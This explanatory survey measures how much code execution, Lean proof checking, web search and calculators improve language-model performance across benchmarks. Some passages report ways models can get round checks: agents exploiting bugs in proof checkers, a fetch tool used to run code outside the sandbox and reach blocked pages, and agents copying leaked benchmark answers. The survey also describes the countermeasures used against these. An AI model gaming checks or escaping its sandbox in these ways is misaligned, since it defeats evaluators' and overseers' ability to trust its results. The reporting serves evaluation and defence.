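These results don't show whether OptiGuide's three agents were better than one. Wu and colleagues tested this with an ablation on the Safeguard, the agent that reviews the Writer's code before it runs. They wrote 100 coding tasks, half safe and half unsafe, and compared using a separate Safeguard with having a single agent both write the code and judge its safety. The separate Safeguard raised the F1 score for identifying unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5.

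This is the paper's best evidence for adding an agent, because the two versions had the same purpose and used the same model. A dedicated reviewer has a shorter prompt with only one task, and the much larger gain for GPT-3.5 suggests that the weaker model had more trouble doing two tasks at once. However, the separate Safeguard also adds a model call for each review. A single agent that wrote the code and then reviewed it with a fresh prompt might provide much of the same benefit. Wu and colleagues did not test this or report how many tokens each version used.

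The even split between safe and unsafe tasks also makes the checker look more useful than it would be in ordinary work. Suppose a checker catches 90% of unsafe requests and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On a balanced test, 90% of its warnings are correct. If only one request in 100 is unsafe, about 8% of its warnings are correct, and users may start to ignore them.

The chess game is a less formal test of a checking agent. Wu and colleagues removed the board agent that validates moves and instead prompted both players to make sure all moves were legal. Illegal moves then disrupted the game. Because the board agent applies the fixed rules of chess, the result mostly shows the value of a reliable external check, which a single-agent system could call as a tool.

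### The group-chat pilot

The group-chat experiment comes closest to testing a team with tools. Wu and colleagues wrote 12 complex tasks and compared the standard pair with the four-agent group that includes an engineer and a critic. They also tried two versions of the manager's prompt for choosing the next speaker. One was written as a role-play, and the other listed the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task.

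| System | Solved, GPT-3.5 | Solved, GPT-4 | Average model calls, GPT-3.5 | Average model calls, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pair | 8 | 9 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Group, role-play selection | 9 | 11 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Group, task-based selection | 7 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With GPT-4, the better group solved two more tasks than the pair, but twelve tasks are too few to show that the group is better. If both systems were equally good and solved 20 of their 24 attempts in total, they would still differ by at least two tasks about 59% of the time.

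The group with task-based selection had the same members and code executor, but with either model it solved fewer tasks than the pair. If these small differences are real, they suggest that extra agents can help or hurt depending on how the manager picks the next speaker.

The group's lower number of model calls is surprising, since a larger team would normally need more. The pair probably made more calls because it often failed to stop. Wu and colleagues counted termination failures for the pair on 9 of the 12 tasks with GPT-3.5 and on 3 with GPT-4, and none for either group. In one example, the pair failed the task and kept repeating the same exchange. A better stopping rule might have removed much of the difference in calls without adding any agents.

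## How much does running code help?

Running code considerably raises models' scores on competition mathematics. In three comparisons on one American exam from 2024, scores rose by 10, 15 and 27 percentage points, in the same range as AutoGen's 14-point gain on MATH. The gain depends on whether the model was trained to use the interpreter and on how many problems it could solve without one.

### Why an interpreter should help

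A model that calculates in text has to predict every digit, and one wrong digit can spoil everything after it. Suppose the model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that a 20-step calculation comes out right is then

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

For 100 steps, the chance falls to 37%. If the model writes a program instead, Python carries out all the steps exactly, and the only remaining risk is a wrong program. In the 20-step case, code is better if the model writes a correct program more than 82% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since a model may notice a slip and fix it, or may misunderstand a rule and get it wrong every time.

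An interpreter also lets a model search through many cases. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, print a solution to a problem about polygons that have m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b. The question is how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, allow such a polygon to fit inside a circle of radius a + b with its corners on the circle. The model first worked out in text that, with x = a/(a + b), the sides have to satisfy

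m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

After working out the geometry, the model wrote a short Python program that tried all 10,000 pairs and looked for a value of x that solves the equation. The program returned 940, the correct answer.

The third benefit of running code is feedback. When a program crashes, the model can use the error message to fix it, as in AutoGen's cycle of running and rewriting code. A mistake in written reasoning produces no such message. Mistakes that don't stop the program can still go unnoticed, as in the share-price example.

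### Programs in place of written arithmetic

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted Codex, an OpenAI programming model, to write its reasoning on word problems as Python programs, which an interpreter ran to get the answers. Codex beat the much larger PaLM-540B, which reasoned in text, by 15 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The two models were trained differently, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much Python added.

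*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared programs with chains of thought more directly, mostly using Codex. Programs did better by about 12% on average across five sets of mathematical word problems and three sets of financial questions. In their basic form, both program-writing methods only hand the calculation to Python, without the agent's cycle of running code, reading the result and trying again.

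### Training with the interpreter

Prompting depends on how well the model can already use code. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to choose when to run a program. The training had two stages.

In the first stage, the researchers replaced the hand calculations in written solutions to mathematics problems with code and its output. They discarded any solution that no longer reached the right answer and trained the model to imitate the rest.

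The second stage was reinforcement learning. Each time the model finished a block of code, the software paused generation, ran the code in a sandbox and added the output or error message to the context before the model continued. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other answer. Code that ran without errors earned nothing extra, so the model had no incentive to write programs that ran but were useless.

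Feng and colleagues tested the result on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students that has 30 problems a year. They ran each problem 32 times and averaged the scores.

| Version of the model | Python | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 26.7 | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning in text, 1,080 steps | No | 40.0 | 36.7 |
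| Imitation stage only | Yes | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| ReTool, 400 steps | Yes | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The text-only version is a reasonable control because it also had an imitation stage, using solutions without code. ReTool beat it by 27 points (about eight problems) on the 2024 exam and by under 13 points (about four problems) on the 2025 exam. Each exam has too few problems for either figure to be a reliable estimate of the gain on mathematics in general.

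The third row shows that the model needed practice to benefit from Python. It could already run Python after the imitation stage, but it did no better than the text-only version. It outperformed that version only after reinforcement learning rewarded it for using Python well.

ReTool also needed fewer training steps, although the amount of computation per step can vary, and the tool version has to run a sandbox. Longer answers don't explain its improvement, because the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 during reinforcement learning as short programs replaced long calculations. By the end, the model used code on nearly 98% of the questions.

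Using tools more doesn't always improve accuracy. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, with an interpreter. With standard training, the model tended to reason in text first and run code late. They then adjusted the training to favour correct answers that used code early. On AIME 2025, the first piece of code moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the average number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy didn't change by a statistically detectable amount.

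### Solutions too long to write out

Lin and Xu also argue mathematically that tools let a model reach solutions it could not reach in text. They were responding to a theory that reinforcement learning can only make a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce. Under that theory, training by reward will never find a solution that the original model has zero probability of writing.

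Their first theorem concerns a problem whose answer is the output of a random oracle, an idealised black box that returns a random string of m bits for each input and always the same string for the same input. A model with access to the box can simply ask it. A model without access has to guess. Let p be the probability that the model with the tool writes a particular correct solution, and q the probability that the same model writes it without the tool. Then

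q = p · 2⁻ᵐ

For m = 100, the model is about 10³⁰ times less likely to write the solution without the tool. Lin and Xu conclude that, above some threshold of probability, every solution available without the tool is also available with it, and the tool adds others.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that the answer can come only from the box. The box is therefore more like a search engine holding a missing fact than a Python interpreter. Python mostly carries out procedures that a model could in principle follow without running code, and the first theorem doesn't rule that out.

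Their second theorem deals with this objection by counting tokens. Lin and Xu group solutions by the algorithm they use. An algorithm is feasible for a model within a budget of B tokens if the model has some chance of writing a solution that uses it and

cost(solution) ≤ B

where the cost includes the prompt, the model's own text, and everything that passes to and from the tool. Checking ten million numbers takes a loop of a few dozen tokens in Python. Written out at ten tokens per number, it takes 100 million tokens. For any fixed budget, there is a problem large enough that the written version no longer fits and the program still does.

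This is closer to what happens in practice, but it rests on several assumptions:

- **The written solution has to go through every step.** A model may instead find a shortcut. In the polygon problem, the sign of the equation's left side minus π at x = 0, ½ and 1 depends only on whether n exceeds 6, m + n exceeds 12 and m exceeds 6. With a little more argument, a person can count the 940 pairs by hand. The theorem is therefore about algorithms a model can't carry out in text, which isn't the same as answers it can't find.
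- **Running time is free.** A program that tries 2¹⁰⁰ cases is short enough for any budget, but it will never finish.
- **Any chance of writing the program counts.** A model that would write the right program once in a billion attempts passes this test.
- **Having the tool can't hurt.** In the proof, a model with a tool can always ignore it and answer as before. A real model may call the tool at the wrong moment or rely on a bad result.

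### Scores with and without Python

Lin and Xu tested the theory by measuring pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If Python only made a model more reliable at solutions it could already find, the text-only model should catch up when given enough attempts. They allowed up to 256 attempts per problem, with at most 16,384 tokens per attempt. The problems came from two editions of AIME and included 512 of the hardest in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad questions.

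| Attempts (k) | AIME 2024: Python / text (%) | AIME 2025: Python / text (%) | Omni-MATH: Python / text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 16 | 90.2 / 83.1 | 91.2 / 76.1 | 72.3 / 55.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

The text-only model never caught up with the model that could run Python. On Omni-MATH, it needed eight attempts to match one attempt with Python. Even that comparison overstates its performance, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, without requiring anyone to identify which one. This is good evidence that the gain doesn't come only from using more tokens.

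The comparison isn't perfectly matched, however, because the model with Python had extra reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in this test appears to be the original Qwen3-8B. Some of the gap at one attempt may therefore come from the training. Lin and Xu have a reason for using the original model, since earlier work found that reinforcement learning in text often improves results on the first attempt but makes them worse than the original model's after many attempts. The original model may be the stronger baseline at 256 attempts.

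With 256 attempts per problem, the model could solve 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems only with Python and 1.8% only without it. The second group is small, at about nine problems, but it shows that a model with a tool doesn't always solve everything it could solve without one.

Python helped even on problems that were not programming exercises. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rate each problem from 1 (abstract) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it). The Python model's lead was widest near the top of the scale, but it was still about 9 points on the most abstract problems. One of its printed solutions suggests how Python helped. The model guessed from a simple case that the answer was √3, used Python to try other cases, which showed that the guess was worth pursuing, and then proved the result with algebra.

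Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model trained for mathematics, scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 in text and 40.0% with code, a difference of three problems, according to published results listed by Feng and colleagues.

These comparisons lose their value as models approach full marks. After 256 attempts on AIME 2024, scores of 96.7% and 90.0% mean 29 and 27 problems solved out of 30. If a model solves 29 without Python, Python can add at most one, and a single lucky answer could have the same effect. Python may still save tokens or help with harder problems, but AIME scores can't show that. AIME remains useful for small models like Qwen3-8B, but for the strongest models of 2026, researchers need problems that those models often fail without Python.

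### Lean, a tool that checks proofs

Python can calculate an answer, but confirming that an argument is valid usually requires a proof assistant such as Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, normally by computer. In Lean, both the theorem and its proof are written as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof.

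An agent can use Lean in the same loop as Python, writing a proof, reading the errors and revising the parts that failed. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) describes systems that do this, and others that look up existing theorems in Lean's libraries. A Python program that runs without errors may still give a wrong answer, whereas a proof that passes Lean's kernel establishes the formal statement, provided the kernel has no relevant bug and the code adds no unproved assumption.

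The formal statement may still differ from the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous, since it could make a hard theorem easy to prove. Buzzard also looked at a large release of mathematics papers from OpenAI. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

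The most prominent example of machine checking is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written by hand.

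The theorem takes only a few lines of Lean. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then s has real part ½, unless s is a negative even integer. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no ordinary value. This definition was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it, so reviewers didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude to state the problem correctly.

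The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

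Several checkers were used because a checker can itself have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that there was a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. People began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a genuine proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless asked, but he built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. It was among the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

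Lean's clearest contribution was to make the result checkable at all. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person almost six months to read at one page a minute without a break. In Sutherland's tests, con-leche checked the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

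It is harder to say how much Lean helped Claude find the proof, because the published checks took place afterwards and there is no comparable attempt without Lean. For an earlier 2026 result on the zeta function, Claude made the discovery first and then formalised it with an Anthropic employee, so Lean mainly confirmed it. The Riemann proof also depended on a skilled person. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that Alpöge guided the work for months.

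Lean also doesn't explain the proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Buzzard said, as quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Mathematicians have begun to work this out, partly with AI's help. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* provides a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, that reduces the theorem to 13 hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't yet prove any of them outright. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

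## How much do search and browsing help?

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, web search and other tools raised the scores of nine recent models by 4 to 13 percentage points. The model that scored highest without tools gained the least. Search can help far more when the answer is on the web and the model never learned it, but the model has to be good at searching.

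### The search loop

An agent usually searches the web with two tools. One takes a query and returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. The other takes an address and returns the text of the page. The agent uses them in a loop:

1. It writes a query based on the question.
2. It reads the results and picks the ones worth opening.
3. It opens a page and looks for the answer, or for a clue such as a name or a date.
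4. It writes a new query using what it has found, or tries a different approach if it has found nothing.
5. It stops when the evidence seems good enough or its budget runs out.

A long search can overflow the context window. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a remedy called context compaction. In some of Anthropic's tests, once the context reaches 200,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces older material with a shorter version and the agent continues. This lets the agent search for much longer, but compaction may drop a detail that later matters.

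Knowing when to stop searching is difficult because the agent has to judge how much it knows. Anthropic found that Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure of in a surprising number of cases. An agent that does this may stop searching too early or never search at all.

Search gives a model information that its training did not. Opus 5's training data ends in May 2026, and its system card is dated 24 July, so the model needed search from the start for events from the previous two months. Search also finds facts too obscure for a model to have memorised and gives the user a page to check the answer against.

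### BrowseComp: access and skill

BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether an agent can find information that is hard to locate. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as entertainment, science, history and politics, and their answers are short and easy to check. An invented example would be a question that asks for a short-lived television series whose composer trained as a vet and whose lead actor grew up in a lighthouse. Anyone who knew the title could check those clues in a few minutes, but no obvious query leads from the clues to the title.

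*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the question writers confirmed ChatGPT could not answer their questions, with or without browsing. An early version of Deep Research, OpenAI's agent for long web searches, also failed. ChatGPT's failures with browsing show that a model can have web access and still lack the skill to find what it needs, but not how common this is, because the writers deliberately kept questions that ChatGPT got wrong.

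ZDNet reported that Deep Research was "still wrong half the time", but agents have since become much better at these searches. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% on BrowseComp and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%. Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, had scored 84.3%. Teams of agents score slightly higher than single agents.

These agents also had more than a browser. Anthropic let Opus 5 run code and write programs that call its search tools, and tested it with budgets of up to 10 million tokens (roughly 12,500 pages of text) per question. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from longer searches, but we can't tell how much without running an older model on the same budget.

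Searches of this length are expensive to test. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* therefore introduces a smaller benchmark of 120 questions taken from the full one, with 60 for developing agents and 60 for testing them. A score near 50% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the smaller benchmark can detect only large differences between agents.

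BrowseComp's short answers also make it simpler than much real research, where the user wants a report. DRACO, a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has 100 research tasks based on real users' queries, and a language model grades each report against criteria written by experts. Anthropic notes that changing the grading model can shift DRACO scores by 10 to 25 points, although the ranking of systems stays the same. An experiment that used DRACO to measure the value of search would therefore need the same grader for runs with and without search, since changing the grader could affect scores more than the tools do.

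### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, and some of the questions include images. They are meant to be hard even for specialists and not quickly answerable by internet search. Several developers have reported their models' scores on the exam both with and without tools, so it provides the best available paired comparison for current models.

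The table below gives the gain in percentage points and the share of the model's errors that the tools removed. If a model scores N without tools and T with them, both in per cent, then

share of errors removed = (T − N) / (100 − N)

This second measure matters because a model with a high score has fewer errors left to fix. A rise from 40% to 52% and a rise from 60% to 68% both remove a fifth of the model's errors.

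The scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. R&D World, a trade publication, compiled the scores for GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the developers' own reports. The rest come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 and its later card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
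|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 | 19 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 | 10 |

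Tools helped every model, but the gains aren't due to search alone. In its tests of Opus 5, Anthropic allowed web search, page fetching, code execution and programs that call the other tools. A model could look up an obscure fact for one question and run a calculation for the next. To separate the effects of search and code, Anthropic would have to repeat the test once without code and once without search.

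Results on ArXivMath, 49 problems drawn from recent research papers, suggest that tools now add little in some kinds of mathematics. Anthropic ran Opus 5 four times on each problem, and its score rose from 90.8% without tools to 91.3% with them, or one more correct answer in 196 attempts. But Opus 5 had little room to improve on these problems, and Humanity's Last Exam may include calculations where code helps more.

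The comparison also doesn't fully control for computation. Anthropic capped both versions of Opus 5 at a million tokens per question, but one may have used more than the other. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens when it had tools, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*.

### Is the benefit shrinking?

The benefit in percentage points has shrunk. The models that scored around 40% without tools gained 11 to 13 points with them, while Fable 5.1, which scored 60.9% without tools, gained only 4.1. Part of the difference is because Fable 5.1 had fewer errors left to fix. But if tools had removed 20% of those errors, as they did for GPT-5.4, it would have gained 7.8 points.

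The share of errors removed is less consistent. For Anthropic's Opus models, it fell from 22% to 16%, then rose to 19%. For the Mythos and Fable models, it fell from 18% to 13% and then to 10%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was only 13%, although that model had more errors to fix than any Claude model except Opus 4.6.

Some of these differences are noise. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 lists new scores for Opus 5, 56.6% without tools and 63.6% with them, which reduce Opus 5's gain from 8.4 points to 7.0. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and their gain is 5.5, 6.0 and 7.4 points in three published pairs of scores. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little. The decline from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.1 is larger, at 3.8 points, but Mythos Preview's bigger token budget may explain some of it.

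Safeguards also affect the scores, because tools can't help with a question that the model refuses to answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in independent testing by Artificial Analysis and refused 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as errors, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right.

There are good reasons to expect some decline. A model that learned more in training has less to look up, and the questions it still gets wrong may need reasoning that no web page contains. Search also can't fix errors in the benchmark's own answers.

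Tools can also turn right answers into wrong ones, and this costs more as models improve. Suppose that a model answers a fraction K of the questions correctly without tools, that tools correct a fraction s of its wrong answers, and that they spoil a fraction h of its right ones. Then

gain = (1 − K)s − Kh

As K rises, there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil, so the gain can shrink even if s and h stay the same. This alone probably doesn't explain the table, though. To account for both Opus 4.6's gain and Fable 5.1's with the same s and h, tools would have to correct about 30% of wrong answers and spoil about 13% of right ones. That second figure seems high, although a model that takes the same test twice will change some of its answers anyway.

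By mid-2026, scores with tools also seemed to have stalled. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 all scored between 64.5% and 65.0%, while their scores without tools ranged from 56.3% to 60.9%. But in November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That score alone doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 uses tools better or knows more.

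### When the benchmark's answers are online

An agent with web search may find the benchmark's answers instead of working them out. People post test questions in datasets, papers, forum threads and blogs, often with the solutions. This form of contamination makes tools look more useful than they are, because it raises only the score with tools. Answers seen during training, by contrast, can raise a model's scores both with and without tools.

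To prevent this, Anthropic blocks any page whose address contains a pattern on a blocklist. The list for Humanity's Last Exam has more than 50 patterns. Some cover whole websites, including Hugging Face, which hosts many AI datasets, and Course Hero, a site for study materials. Others cover single papers, social media posts, code repositories and a page on the shopping site AliExpress.

A blocklist covers only pages that someone has already found, so an agent can still read a question that a blogger has copied to a new address. For BrowseComp, Anthropic adds a second filter, which blocks any page or search result whose text contains "browsecomp". This catches new pages that name the benchmark but misses any that reproduce a question without naming it. Blocking a site like Hugging Face can also make a score too low, because the site has useful pages unrelated to the test.

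After Opus 5's run on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read every transcript and flag any in which the agent seemed to have taken an answer from a source about the benchmark. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. This rule is strict, because the agent might have solved some of those questions without the leaked answer. The review also depends on Opus 4.8 noticing the leak.

Reviews can miss answers that a model reached in unintended ways. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's BrowseComp score from 83.97% to 83.73%, a difference of about three questions out of 1,266, after an improved review flagged more such answers.

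Contamination would have to be far more common than that to explain the gains on Humanity's Last Exam. Opus 5's 8.4 points correspond to 210 questions, so at least that many leaked answers would have had to get past both the blocklist and the review. That seems unlikely, but the BrowseComp correction is only a rough guide, because it concerns a different benchmark and counts only the cases the second review caught. For Fable 5.1, about 100 undetected leaks would account for the whole gain.

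Page fetching created another way around these controls. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model whose fetch tool accepted any address could use public web services to run its own JavaScript outside the sandbox. That code could make any web request, presumably including requests for blocked pages. For Fable 5.1's test, Anthropic limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results or links on pages the model had opened.

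### Reading a patient's chart through a tool

A tool may also help when it supplies no new information. Turk (2026), in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, compared putting a patient's whole medical chart in the prompt with making the model read the same chart through a tool. The tool returned one of ten sections at a time, such as diagnoses, medications or procedures.

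The cases came from tumour boards, meetings where specialists decide how to treat a cancer patient. Turk tested whether the models' recommendations changed when the chart did, not whether they recommended the best treatment. Software added or deleted a record of surgery, and each model made recommendations for both versions of the chart. If the software deleted an operation, for example, the model should no longer describe drug treatment as a follow-up to surgery. A second model scored each pair of recommendations, giving 1 for the correct change, 0.5 if the model acknowledged the new facts but kept its recommendations, and 0 for no change.

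Each of six models faced up to 100 such changes.

| Model | Whole chart in prompt | Chart read with tool | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.070 | 0.273 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.065 | 0.235 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 12.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.170 | 0.230 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.135 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0 |

Five of the six models improved, but GPT-5.4 mini's gain could easily be due to chance, since the tool raised its score in 19 cases and lowered it in 13. For Sonnet 4.6, the tool helped in 34 cases and hurt in only one.

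Much of the improvement comes from half marks, which models earn by acknowledging the new facts without acting on them. With the tool, GPT-5 did this in 31% of cases instead of 9%, and made the correct change in 8% instead of 2%. Grok 4.20 made the correct change in 5% of cases with or without the tool, so its whole gain came from half marks. A doctor using these models with the tool would see more mentions of the patient's surgical history, but usually the same recommendations.

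One possible explanation is that a model notices a fact more easily when it has just asked for that part of the chart than when the fact is buried in a document of around 80,000 characters. But asking isn't always enough. GPT-5.4 read much the same sections as the other models and still rarely changed its advice, so Turk suggested that its problem was responding to the information rather than finding it.

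However, the two versions differed in more than the tool. The agents also had a different prompt, made seven or eight tool calls per case, and saw at most 8 kilobytes of any section. Turk proposes a control that would give each model the same extracts without the loop. If scores rose just as much, the cause would be the shorter, better organised text.

The test cases had problems too. Medical professionals reviewed 49 of the surgery cases, and 29 were flagged as medically incoherent by at least one reviewer. In some, the software had added a curative operation to the chart of a patient whose cancer had already spread. A model that sensibly ignored such an entry scored zero. In others, the software could delete an operation from the list of procedures but leave a mention of it elsewhere in the notes. A model with the whole chart would see the contradiction and might reasonably leave its advice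 unchanged, while an agent that had read only part of the chart might miss it and earn a higher score.

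## When do tools add nothing or make answers worse?

Tools add nothing when a model can do the task without them, and they make answers worse when calling them disrupts reasoning that would otherwise have succeeded. In a 2026 experiment, three models scored 14 to 33 percentage points lower on school mathematics with a calculator than without one. Badly designed tools and very large tool sets can also cancel the benefit of using tools.

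### A calculator that lowered scores

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K and HotpotQA. The agents had a calculator for GSM8K. For HotpotQA, they could also search for sentences, read them and compare values.

The researchers used five versions of each problem: the original and four with extra sentences that a solver doesn't need. One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in April and May, for example, and an altered version adds that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer. The models then attempted every version under four conditions:

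1. **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step without tools.
2. **Tool-style prompt:** the prompt follows the format used for tool calls, but there are still no tools.
3. **Empty tools:** the model can call tools, but each call returns a placeholder instead of a result.
4. **Working tools:** the calls return real results.

The GSM8K scores below are averages over all five versions.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
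|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.44 | 91.40 | 90.72 |
| Tool-style prompt | 84.84 | 78.56 | 86.76 |
| Empty tools | 30.64 | 50.92 | 48.84 |
| Working tools | 52.08 | 75.76 | 76.60 |

The total effect of the tools is the sum of the changes from each condition to the next:

Acc(Full) − Acc(CoT) = Δcmp + Δfrc + Δsty

Acc(Full) is accuracy with working tools, and Acc(CoT) is accuracy with chain of thought. Δsty is the change from adopting the tool-style prompt, Δfrc the change from adding empty tools, and Δcmp the change from making the tools work. For Qwen3-4B, the sum is

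+21.44 − 54.20 − 0.60 = −33.36

Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure the "tool-use tax". They report that the procedure lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 54 points and that the calculator's results restored only 21 of them.

On HotpotQA, the net loss was much smaller, at 2.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 1.1 for Qwen3-32B and 0.6 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's loss amounts to about 11 answers out of 1,785, so it could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one disrupted step can ruin a long calculation, whereas a model answering a factual question can often fall back on other evidence or its own knowledge.

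The calculator lowered all three models' scores even more on the original GSM8K problems than on those with extra sentences, so the extra sentences don't explain the loss. On the original problems, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% without the calculator and 51.2% with it. Zhang and colleagues presented the experiment as a test of distracting text, but the results are better evidence of how these agents used a calculator.

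### How much of the loss came from the prompt?

The 54-point figure probably overstates the cost of calling a tool. The agent's prompt told the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute in its head. If a model obeys and receives an empty result, it has no number to report. This lowers the score with empty tools, which makes Δfrc look more harmful and Δcmp more helpful by the same amount. The errors cancel when we add the two terms:

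Δcmp + Δfrc = 52.08 − 84.84 = −32.76

With this prompt, adding a working calculator lowered Qwen3-4B's score by about 33 points, but the prompt may also explain much of that loss. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for the reasoning first, while the agent's prompt asked for the final answer and then a brief explanation. Qwen3-4B called the calculator an average of only 1.4 times per problem, and 58% of its errors involved too few successful calculator steps.

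Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the loss with G-STEP, a small classifier that runs when the agent tries to finish and can send it back for another calculation. On problems not used to train the classifier, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%. Telling the model to reason in words before recalculating raised the score to 74.9%, still below the 82.6% the model scored with chain of thought. A prompt that asked for written reasoning from the start might have avoided some of the loss.

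There is also evidence that models can mishandle a correct result. In another condition, the calculator always returned the right final answer, but GPT-4.1-mini scored only 82.2%, about 8 points below its score without tools. This test is also flawed, because when the model called the calculator for an intermediate step, it received the final answer instead and may have used that number in further calculations.

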